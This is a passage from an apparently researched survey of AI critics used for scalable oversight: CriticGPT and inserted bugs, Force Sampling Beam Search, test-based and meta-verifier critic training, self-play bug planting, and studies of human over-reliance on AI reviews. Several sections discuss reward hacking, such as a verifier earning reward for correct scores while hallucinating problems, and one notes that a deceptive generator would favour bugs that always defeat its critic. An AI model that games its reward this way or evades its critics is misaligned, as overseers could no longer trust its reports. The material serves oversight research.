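Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided reviewers wrote, yet their total, including adopted critiques, was only about 50% higher. So assisted reviewers wrote roughly half as many critiques themselves as unaided reviewers did. Some of the critiques they didn't write must have covered problems the model had already named, but they may also have searched less carefully once they had a list.

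In one published example, a summary about the screenwriter Andrew Birkin included a planted claim that he had moved into a silver bus. The unaided reviewer wrote that the summary "misconstrues certain details of the text", while the assisted reviewer adopted a critique saying that the passage did not mention Birkin moving into a silver bus. That critique had a helpfulness score of 0.87.

The other summary described the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury. The planter had deleted a sentence saying that there were almost 50 responsibilities, so the few listed looked like the whole set. Neither reviewer noticed. The assisted reviewer adopted the model's objection that the Treasury is not the same as its customs division, even though the model had given this critique a helpfulness score of only 0.04 and the reviewer could see the score.

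Recent experiments have examined more closely how people perform when an assistant is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with various kinds of help. When shown a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. One form of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

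*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped people, on balance, to review court rulings against people who had not responded to a claim. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's incorrect recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the errors they missed.

A verdict is easier to accept blindly than a critique, which gives the reviewer something specific to check. The reviewer who read that the passage didn't mention a silver bus could search the passage for one. Reviewers in the 2022 study always had the passage and could read it in minutes, so they had about the best possible conditions for catching a mistaken critic.

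### An easy task

OpenAI said the main limitation was that the task is fairly easy for people, who understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. Saunders and colleagues thought this left little room for critiques to help, and warned that a positive result might not recur on harder tasks.

Unaided reviewers caught 27% of the flaws, which complicates the first half of that argument because it left plenty for a critic to find. The reviewers could probably have found the flaws they missed. For example, anyone who had read the relevant sentence about the Azerbaijani ministry could have seen that it did not mention judges. But reviewers were allowed to skip parts of the passage, and a critique could direct them back to a part they had skipped or read too quickly.

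If critiques worked mainly by directing attention, they should also help with other flaws that people can recognise once they look in the right place. The result is much weaker evidence about flaws that a reviewer could not recognise even then, for example because they require specialist knowledge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that this distinction matters. It reports two studies in which simple oversight methods gave no overall advantage, and it reanalyses data from more optimistic earlier work. The methods in that earlier work succeeded probably in part because people knew things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

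In the 2022 study, contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the summaries by the most capable models, compared with less than 15% for the least capable. But larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, and this ability improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues found less clear results on their artificial tasks, and they did not know whether the trend would hold if developers trained both the generator and the critic by reinforcement learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the trend as a reason to study how critics change with scale.

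### One pool of contractors

The people who wrote critiques to train the critic, planted the flaws, reviewed the summaries and graded the results all came from the same pool of contractors. They had received similar instructions and had probably developed similar ideas about what counts as a flaw. A critic trained to imitate them is therefore likely to be good at finding the flaws they plant. Its training critiques were typically of model-written summaries, not summaries with planted flaws. But a contractor who planted flaws by omitting details or altering facts used the same categories of flaw that the critic had learned. Saunders and colleagues describe the arrangement as using the models to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful".

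Planters were in some ways the best people to grade the reviews, because each knew exactly what the flaw was, but they also had to decide how precise a critique must be to count. The unaided reviewer of the Birkin summary may well have noticed the silver bus and not mentioned it. A strict planter would record a miss but would count the assisted reviewer's more specific critique as a catch. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from better-written critiques, even if the reviewers had noticed the same things. The validity judgements are even less reliable. Planters had to rule on complaints about parts of a summary they had believed were correct, and when contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time.

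The researchers first tried a test closer to what RLHF requires, in which people decide which of two summaries is better. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer and measured whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. Critiques written by the model produced a small improvement that was within the noise. Measuring it properly would have taken far more labelling, so the researchers switched to asking reviewers to look for flaws.

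## How a critic for code was trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI's 2022 critic learned to write critiques by imitating contractors. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF instead, so contractors mostly ranked model-written critiques. They kept the procedure close to ChatGPT's to see how much training on critiques in particular would add. Their main addition was tampering with the code that the critic would review.

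### Inserting the bugs

The code came from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then inserted a bug and wrote a description of it.

Contractors had access to a critic while inserting bugs. If it caught a bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to insert a trickier one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler, and the researchers found them harder to spot.

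The rule is more lenient than it may sound. If a critic catches a bug with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that it misses at least once in three attempts is

$$1 - q^3$$

A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time would pass about half the time, and one caught 90% of the time would still pass 27% of the time. So the rule mainly screened out bugs that the critic caught almost every time. That may have suited training, since a critic learns little about finding a bug from a set of critiques that all missed it.

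Over several months of data collection, the researchers twice updated the critic that contractors had to fool. Contractors wrote many bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early version of CriticGPT, so the training data partly reflected the critic's own weaknesses.

Dividing the paper's token totals by its average lengths gives about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones. That is a smaller majority than the paper suggests when it says the "large majority" of the training data came from tampering. The programs were short; the altered ones averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% of them had 660 or fewer.

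### Ranking the critiques

After altering a program, the same contractor compared four critiques of it. Models had written three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions.

| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the recorded bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
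| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | the worst | the best |

If a program contained several inserted bugs, the contractor answered the first question for each one. Contractors also had to explain their ratings. More experienced colleagues checked a random sample of the work, covering 14% of tasks for the median contractor.

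Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than the gold critique.

The reward model learned to predict only the answers to the last question, so the recorded bug influenced training only through its effect on the overall ranking. Contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. They still had to use their own judgement when, for example, choosing between a critique that caught the bug but invented another and one that missed the bug but made no false claims.

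### Why the recorded bug helps

Contractors agreed most often about whether a critique had caught the recorded bug, and having a description of the bug may also have helped them agree on which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues measured how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Raters often disagreed about critiques of low-rated ChatGPT code with no recorded bug, but they agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the description, because the two sets contained different programs. The inserted bugs were also fairly severe, which could have made it easier to prefer the critique that found one.

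Even a moderate improvement in agreement can make the training data much cleaner. Suppose that one critique in each pair really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Suppose two raters are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. If they agree 60% of the time, about 28% of their individual preferences are wrong. If they agree 80% of the time, only about 11% are wrong. These figures are invented, but the researchers suspected a similar effect in their own data. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers thought this was probably because noisier rankings had produced a worse reward model.

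### From rankings to a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on all of their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as their computing budget allowed.

The researchers then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring critiques more likely while limiting how far the critic changes at each step. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), but the critic received less fine-tuning.

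PPO used only the reward model's scores. At this stage nobody ran the code or checked a critique against the recorded bug, so a false claim could earn a high score if it resembled claims that contractors had liked. This weakness is common in RLHF, including when it is used to train models to write code.

To measure how much the training helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of many sizes, whose pre-training compute ranged from about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did critics trained on critique rankings. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model trained with the ordinary ChatGPT procedure would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match their critic.

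The paper describes this extrapolation as naive. The extrapolation also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind the critic was trained on. The number might be much smaller for bugs in ordinary ChatGPT code.

### Making the critic say more

After reinforcement learning, a larger share of the critic's claims were true, but it made fewer claims and so could miss real bugs. McAleese and colleagues countered this with Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which generates many critiques from the critic and uses the reward model to choose among them, without further training.

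FSBS takes advantage of the fixed marker that opens each quotation in CriticGPT's critiques. If software adds that marker to an unfinished critique, the model has to quote some code and will then normally comment on it. The search works as follows:

1. Open a quotation and have the critic write four different continuations. Each one is a full critique, which may go on to quote further passages.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
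3. Remove the signal that ended each of these two critiques, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. Open a new quotation and write four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques.
4. Keep the best two again, and continue in this way until there have been four rounds in total.
5. Choose the final critique from all those written in any round.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, so the search chooses among

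$$4 \times [2 \times 3 + 1] = 28$$

candidates. Between rounds, only the reward score counts. The final choice maximises

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quotations}$$

where $\lambda$ is the length modifier. Since early critiques remain candidates, the search can still return a short one.

The length modifier is how much reward score the search will give up for one more quotation. Suppose three of the candidates have the following invented scores.

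| Candidate | Reward score | Quotations | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.2 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Long | 0.7 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

With no bonus for length, the short critique has the highest total score. The medium one scores highest when the bonus is 0.2, and the long one when it is 0.5, even though the reward model gives the long critique a much lower score. Raising the bonus therefore reduces missed bugs but increases hallucinated problems and nitpicks.

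McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quotations. They used the setting that averaged four for the standard CriticGPT, but did not know which would be best for RLHF.

The search did not replace training the critic. When the researchers applied it to ChatGPT with the same reward model, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached CriticGPT's precision. ChatGPT also quoted more passages, averaging four to seven at the same four settings.

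### Tests in place of raters

Contractors did most of the work in this procedure, inserting bugs and ranking critiques. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to train critics without people doing either job. The simplest way for code is to use tests.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic by having it comment on a generator's attempts at programming problems. The generator then revised each attempt, and the critic received a reward if the new program passed all the tests. This method doesn't require inserted bugs, because the generator makes plenty of mistakes on its own.

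Xie and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. A model wrote critiques with the test results in front of it, then learned to write similar critiques without them. For the reinforcement learning stage, they found PPO unstable and instead used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and each one receives an adjusted reward of

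$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the revised program passed and 0 if it failed, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a critique more likely if its revision did better than the group's average.

On a set of hard competition problems, the generator solved 7.88% alone and 8.36% after critiquing its own attempts. With the trained critic, it solved 11.76%, or 15.15% after three rounds of critique and revision. The reinforcement learning stage also reduced the harm from false objections. After supervised fine-tuning alone, critiques turned 3.03% of all solutions from right to wrong, more than a third of those that had been right. After reinforcement learning, they turned only 0.85% from right to wrong. The critic loses its reward when a false objection spoils a working program, so the tests partly serve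 the same purpose as the "fake problem" question on OpenAI's form.

The reward does not depend on whether a person could understand the critique. A critique that names the wrong bug earns full reward if the generator happens to fix the program while responding to it. The method also needs tests, but McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would eventually work for open-ended tasks where success can't be measured automatically.

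Other researchers have trained critics mainly to improve the code that models write. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains on the changing output of a code-writing model, so it learns to recognise that model's current mistakes. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes rewards for correct critiques with ordinary reinforcement learning on code. Training on critiques alone produced a worse coder than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, as both teacher and judge for small critics. These critics improved the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6% to 16.0%.

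### Checking whether the problems exist

Mathematical proofs have no test suite, so training a critic for proofs poses a problem closer to OpenAI's original one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with model-written proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Its critic, called a verifier, had to list the problems in a proof and then predict its score. The verifier earned more reward the closer its prediction came to the expert's score.

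This left a loophole. For a flawed proof, the verifier could predict the right score and earn full reward while hallucinating the problems that supposedly justified it. Shao and colleagues closed it with a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied its judgement into the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

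The verifier now received little reward for a correct score if it justified that score with invented problems. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the increase may reflect what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better analysis.

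The same two models eventually labelled new training data. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels matched expert judgements well. However, a proof would still receive a 1 if the verifier missed its error in every analysis, and the next verifier would then be trained to treat that proof as sound.

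### Models that plant the errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, came closest to Leike's proposal that models should plant flaws for critics to find. They trained two copies of a small model to play against each other on mathematics problems. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a solution so that it is wrong, and the other, the critic, tries to spot the error. If the critic succeeds, it gains a point and the generator loses one. If it fails, the scoring is reversed. The critic also sees correct steps, so it cannot win by objecting to everything.

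Before an altered step enters the game, a third model repeatedly tries to finish the solution from the original step and from the altered one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This partly addresses Filan's worry about harmless changes passed off as serious ones, since a harmless change would not stop the third model from solving the problem. The test also discards any real error that the third model can recover from. After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on one benchmark of reasoning errors rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

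*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) plants falsehoods in the critique instead of the solution. When a solution is correct, a misleading critic claims it contains an error, and the model that wrote the solution is rewarded for refusing to change its answer.

Most work on using models to plant bugs in code aims to train models to repair bugs, not explain them, but it still shows what kinds of bugs models plant. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) had a coding agent create bugs in two ways. The agent was either told to introduce a bug or asked to add a feature without breaking anything, in which case only results that broke an existing test were kept. The deliberate bugs changed 1.3 files on average, compared with 4.2 for the accidental ones. They were also less varied. Most were either errors in keeping track of a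 program's state or mistakes about shared and copied data, like those `[[]] * n` can cause. The mix of accidental bugs was closer to that found in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones, although the deliberate ones were harder for GPT-4o.

This counts against McAleese and colleagues' hope that bugs planted by a model would resemble its usual errors, at least when the model is only told to plant one. They had proposed training models to plant bugs, which could turn out differently.

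Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, did train the planter. One model both plants bugs in real software projects and repairs them. With plain instructions, its bugs collapsed into superficial one-line changes, so the researchers told it to delete code or undo past changes. If the model repairs a valid bug in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the planter earns

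$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The planter receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts, but only 0.1 for one that it repairs half the time. The reward for a bug that the model never repairs is −0.8. This penalty makes sense for training, because a model learns nothing from a task at which it always fails. But a deceptive generator would benefit from bugs that always defeat the other side, and this reward trains the planter to avoid them.

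Rewarding a model for planting difficult bugs can also make the bugs less realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both planter and fixer. The planter drifted towards difficult but odd bugs, and the fixer became better at repairing those but later got worse at repairing bugs that came from people. To correct this, they rewarded the planter for bugs that resembled a reference set of 900 and mixed bugs from that set into the fixer's training. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play.

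Human annotators supplied half of the reference bugs, either by editing errors into correct programs or by altering a model's failed attempts. They planted only enough bugs to show the model what a realistic one looks like.

Written rules can also replace some of a human planter's judgement. *WitnessGym* (2026) instructs its planting model to make a change that is "localized, realistic, and consistent with the repository style" and that makes a given command fail. The model must not change the tests and may run the command at most three times. Because the change must be localised, these bugs, like those CriticGPT was trained on, do not extend across a large program.

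### OpenAI's later code reviewer

Maja Trębacz, who devised FSBS, later worked on a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex model. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read one short block of code, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole project and run the program. When the researchers gave these abilities to an ordinary GPT-5 model, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. The researchers do not publish the training recipe or mention inserted bugs.

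They also put a value on each comment, where the length modifier had treated all quotations alike. If $p$ is the chance that a reported bug is real, a comment is worth making when

$$p \times (\text{cost saved}) - (\text{cost of checking}) - (1-p) \times (\text{cost of a false alarm}) > 0$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. If fixing the bug now would save an hour, the reviewer should mention it when the probability $p$ that it is real is above about 21%. If fixing it now would save only ten minutes, $p$ has to be above 75%.

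Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic for training models and a critic for helping people should be separate. The first can raise many false alarms and can use extra information about the task. The second has to work out what the programmer intended, and people will ignore it if it is often wrong. CriticGPT fell between the two, since people read its critiques to produce training data.

Some of the strongest reviewers are now general coding agents that researchers simply ask to review a change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on bugs from the history of public software projects. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments.

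## What reviewers and critics catch, alone and together

To compare CriticGPT with people, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code and write their own critiques. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline examples but did so only 4% of the time, typically because the text was not in English or the task was broken. Although the programs were usually short, the median critique took around 50 minutes.

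Contractors from the same pool then graded the critiques, though never their own. Each grader compared four critiques of one program without knowing which came from people and which from models.

### People alone and critics alone

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On the same code, graders preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

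CriticGPT's training on bugs of this kind may explain some of its lead, but it can't explain ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT had no such training and was only prompted for a critique. If anything, the choice of bugs put the models at a disadvantage, because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model sometimes missed.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques closely and offer three explanations, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model, they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

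The first explanation makes the result look less like a difference in ability. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, so a contractor who wrote up one problem and stopped would tend to lose to a model that listed four. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by paying for longer reviews, but that would not have helped much when contractors lacked the relevant knowledge. A contractor could look up an unfamiliar function, but only after suspecting that something was wrong with it.

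People's critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than those of either model. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but its rate was "still quite high". McAleese and colleagues think one could surely find people who would outperform the models. They tested the people OpenAI actually employed, which is the relevant comparison for RLHF but doesn't show how well the best human reviewers would do.

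### Starting from a pre-filled critique

Assisted contractors opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique, and they could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. A contractor who changed nothing would therefore submit CriticGPT's critique as written, whereas in the 2022 summary experiment a critique entered the review only if the reviewer clicked on it.

One of the paper's samples gives an idea of what there was to do. A user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with that name. CriticGPT objects that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder, which is correct:

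```python
>>> "/safedir_private/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")
True
```

CriticGPT also warns about symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location, and recommends the function `os.path.commonpath`. That function would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with symlinks, because it only compares the text of the two paths. In other comments, CriticGPT criticizes the code for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates how serious these issues are. A careful reviewer would keep the first comment, correct its advice, and tone down or delete the rest.

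In practice, contractors mostly left comments as they were or deleted them. They reworded comments less often, and they seldom added new ones.

The results suggest that people in the teams mainly filtered CriticGPT's critiques. Teams hallucinated fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided people. Graders counted a critique as comprehensive if it missed no clear and severe problem. Teams wrote comprehensive critiques substantially more often than people alone, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. This comparison depends on a more subjective judgement because the paper doesn't report a separate catch rate for teams.

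Filtering still helped. At the same level of comprehensiveness, teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic alone did at any length-modifier setting the researchers tried.

Graders also gave an overall preference. The table shows the results for natural flaws that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, with ties counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Won by the first | 69% confidence interval |
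|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unaided people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People with CriticGPT against unaided people | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The table does not compare the team with CriticGPT directly, but the paper's rating system (Elo, also used in chess) allows an estimate. CriticGPT's odds of beating an unaided person are 0.628/0.372, or about 1.69, and the team's are 0.604/0.396, or about 1.53. Dividing the first by the second gives CriticGPT odds of 1.11 against the team, so it would win about 53% of the time. The intervals are too wide to distinguish that from an even contest. There is good evidence that graders preferred assisted critiques to unaided ones, but no sign that they preferred assisted critiques to CriticGPT's own.

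### When a person can improve on the critic

Suppose a critic reports a fraction $c$ of the flaws. A reviewer keeps each correct critique with probability $k$, and finds each flaw that the critic missed with probability $a$. The team's catch rate is

$$C_{\text{team}} = ck + (1-c)\,a$$

A reviewer who only filters has $a = 0$, so the team can't catch more than the critic. It catches more only if the reviewer finds enough new flaws to make up for the correct critiques that he or she deletes:

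$$a > \frac{c\,(1-k)}{1-c}$$

If a critic catches 75% of flaws and a reviewer wrongly deletes 5% of its correct critiques, the reviewer has to find 15% of the flaws the critic missed to keep the catch rate from falling. If the critic catches 95%, the same reviewer has to find 95% of the missed flaws, which are probably the hardest ones. As critics improve, a person is more likely to lower the catch rate, even if the person is still useful for removing false complaints.

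Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the stronger partner alone. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists with AI assistance typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual brief arousals in sleep recordings, but they often beat it on the overall counts that matter clinically. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the AI outperformed unaided reviewers of court rulings on every legal requirement, and reviewers who used it generally outperformed both.

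The court reviewers had an advantage over code reviewers because the AI gave a recommendation on each of a fixed list of requirements, so they could correct it by disagreeing with a specific recommendation. When a critic overlooks a bug, the code reviewer has no comment to disagree with and has to search the program.

### A test with professional developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating OpenAI's comparison. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, and 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time and had been asked in one sentence for a detailed code review. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers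 had written that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
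| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review made the developers' final reviews longer but did not help them find more of the planted issues. It had named 42% of those issues on average before the developers began. The developers reported 50%, but they would have reported about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58) if they had searched as well as they did without help and their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's.

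This may be because ChatGPT found mostly issues that developers would have found anyway, or because the developers searched less once they had a list. Their comments at least partly support the second explanation. Developers who started from a supplied review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned, while those who worked alone ranged more widely and differed more from one another. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own.

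The experiment was small, and it doesn't prove that ChatGPT's review was useless. In the statistical model, the review changed the log-odds of finding an issue by −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351, so it could plausibly have halved the odds or nearly doubled them. A developer who finds half the issues alone might find anywhere from about 33% to 66% of them with the review.

The planted issues also differed from OpenAI's. Roughly two thirds of those in the Python programs and more than three quarters of those in the Java programs made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, without causing wrong results. Two outside developers still rated the planted issues as more severe on average than ChatGPT's additional complaints, at 2.2 compared with 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base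 8.

Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of its comments, so a better critic would have helped them a lot. It would not have saved them time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. Every comment in that review was true, so the experiment can't show whether developers kept the comments because they had checked them or because they trusted the tool.

The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest, because in both, people who started from a model's critique got results close to the model's own. CriticGPT was much better than OpenAI's contractors at finding bugs, so staying close to its critiques helped them. ChatGPT's reviews named slightly fewer planted issues than Tufano and colleagues' developers found alone, which explains why developers who relied on those reviews did no better.

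No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model, giving its critiques to some human reviewers of planted flaws and not to others. Yang and colleagues warned in 2026 against trusting AI reviews too much, but they relied on a controlled experiment with the findings just described. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in code for people to review, but it tested the effect of labeling the code as written by a language model.

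*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on planted bugs without any human reviewers. Each experiment used only five short functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating a value between two known ones). In one experiment, all five AI reviews objected to an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct. A person who only filtered those reviews would have missed the bug every time.

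### Noticing that the AI is wrong

When a reviewer and the critic miss the same flaw, the reviewer may have trusted the critic too much or may have missed the flaw anyway. *Human-AI Complementarity* therefore measures over-reliance by whether people with an assistant do worse than people without one on the items the assistant gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not on questions where the model had low confidence.

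*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured this by planting errors in the AI's judgements instead of in the work. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention the alterations.

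The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also raised false alarms by rating 10% of the AI's sound scores that low. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% when the score was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. They noticed unearned praise (51%) more often than unearned criticism (40%), which is the error a critic makes when it invents problems.

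These experts formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, as Tufano and colleagues recommend, and still let more than half of the planted errors pass. But the task was subjective, and their original scores agreed only moderately with one another, so an AI score two points from their own may have looked like a reasonable difference of opinion. A claim that a function returns the wrong number is easier to check than a score like this.

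Catching an error also had little effect on what the experts did next. They changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was sound. Because they seldom changed their scores, they avoided most of the bad advice but also ignored much of the good advice. For instance, the narrator of a video about cell division places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI detected this error, but all 12 experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

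On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No comparison group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when error is measured against scores based only on the experts' first opinions.

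### Reviewing work that an agent has finished

Two other studies from 2026 used newer systems and tasks closer to current practice, but neither gave reviewers critiques. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. The researchers had arranged for some of the agent's code to contain a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

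They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they failed, they were usually sure they had succeeded, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had succeeded. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each attempt went wrong. One function was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero, but running the supplied example again would not. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, they produced it but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

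Most of these failures happened at the stage where a critique would be most useful. Someone who reads "this function ignores refunds" knows what to test. The experiment suggests that critiques could still help people considerably with modern agents' work if the critic finds the defect, but it does not show that they would, because nobody in it received a critique.

Participants were more alert just after they had seen the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so chance may explain much of it. If the pattern is real, a critic that is nearly always right could make people less likely to notice when it is wrong.

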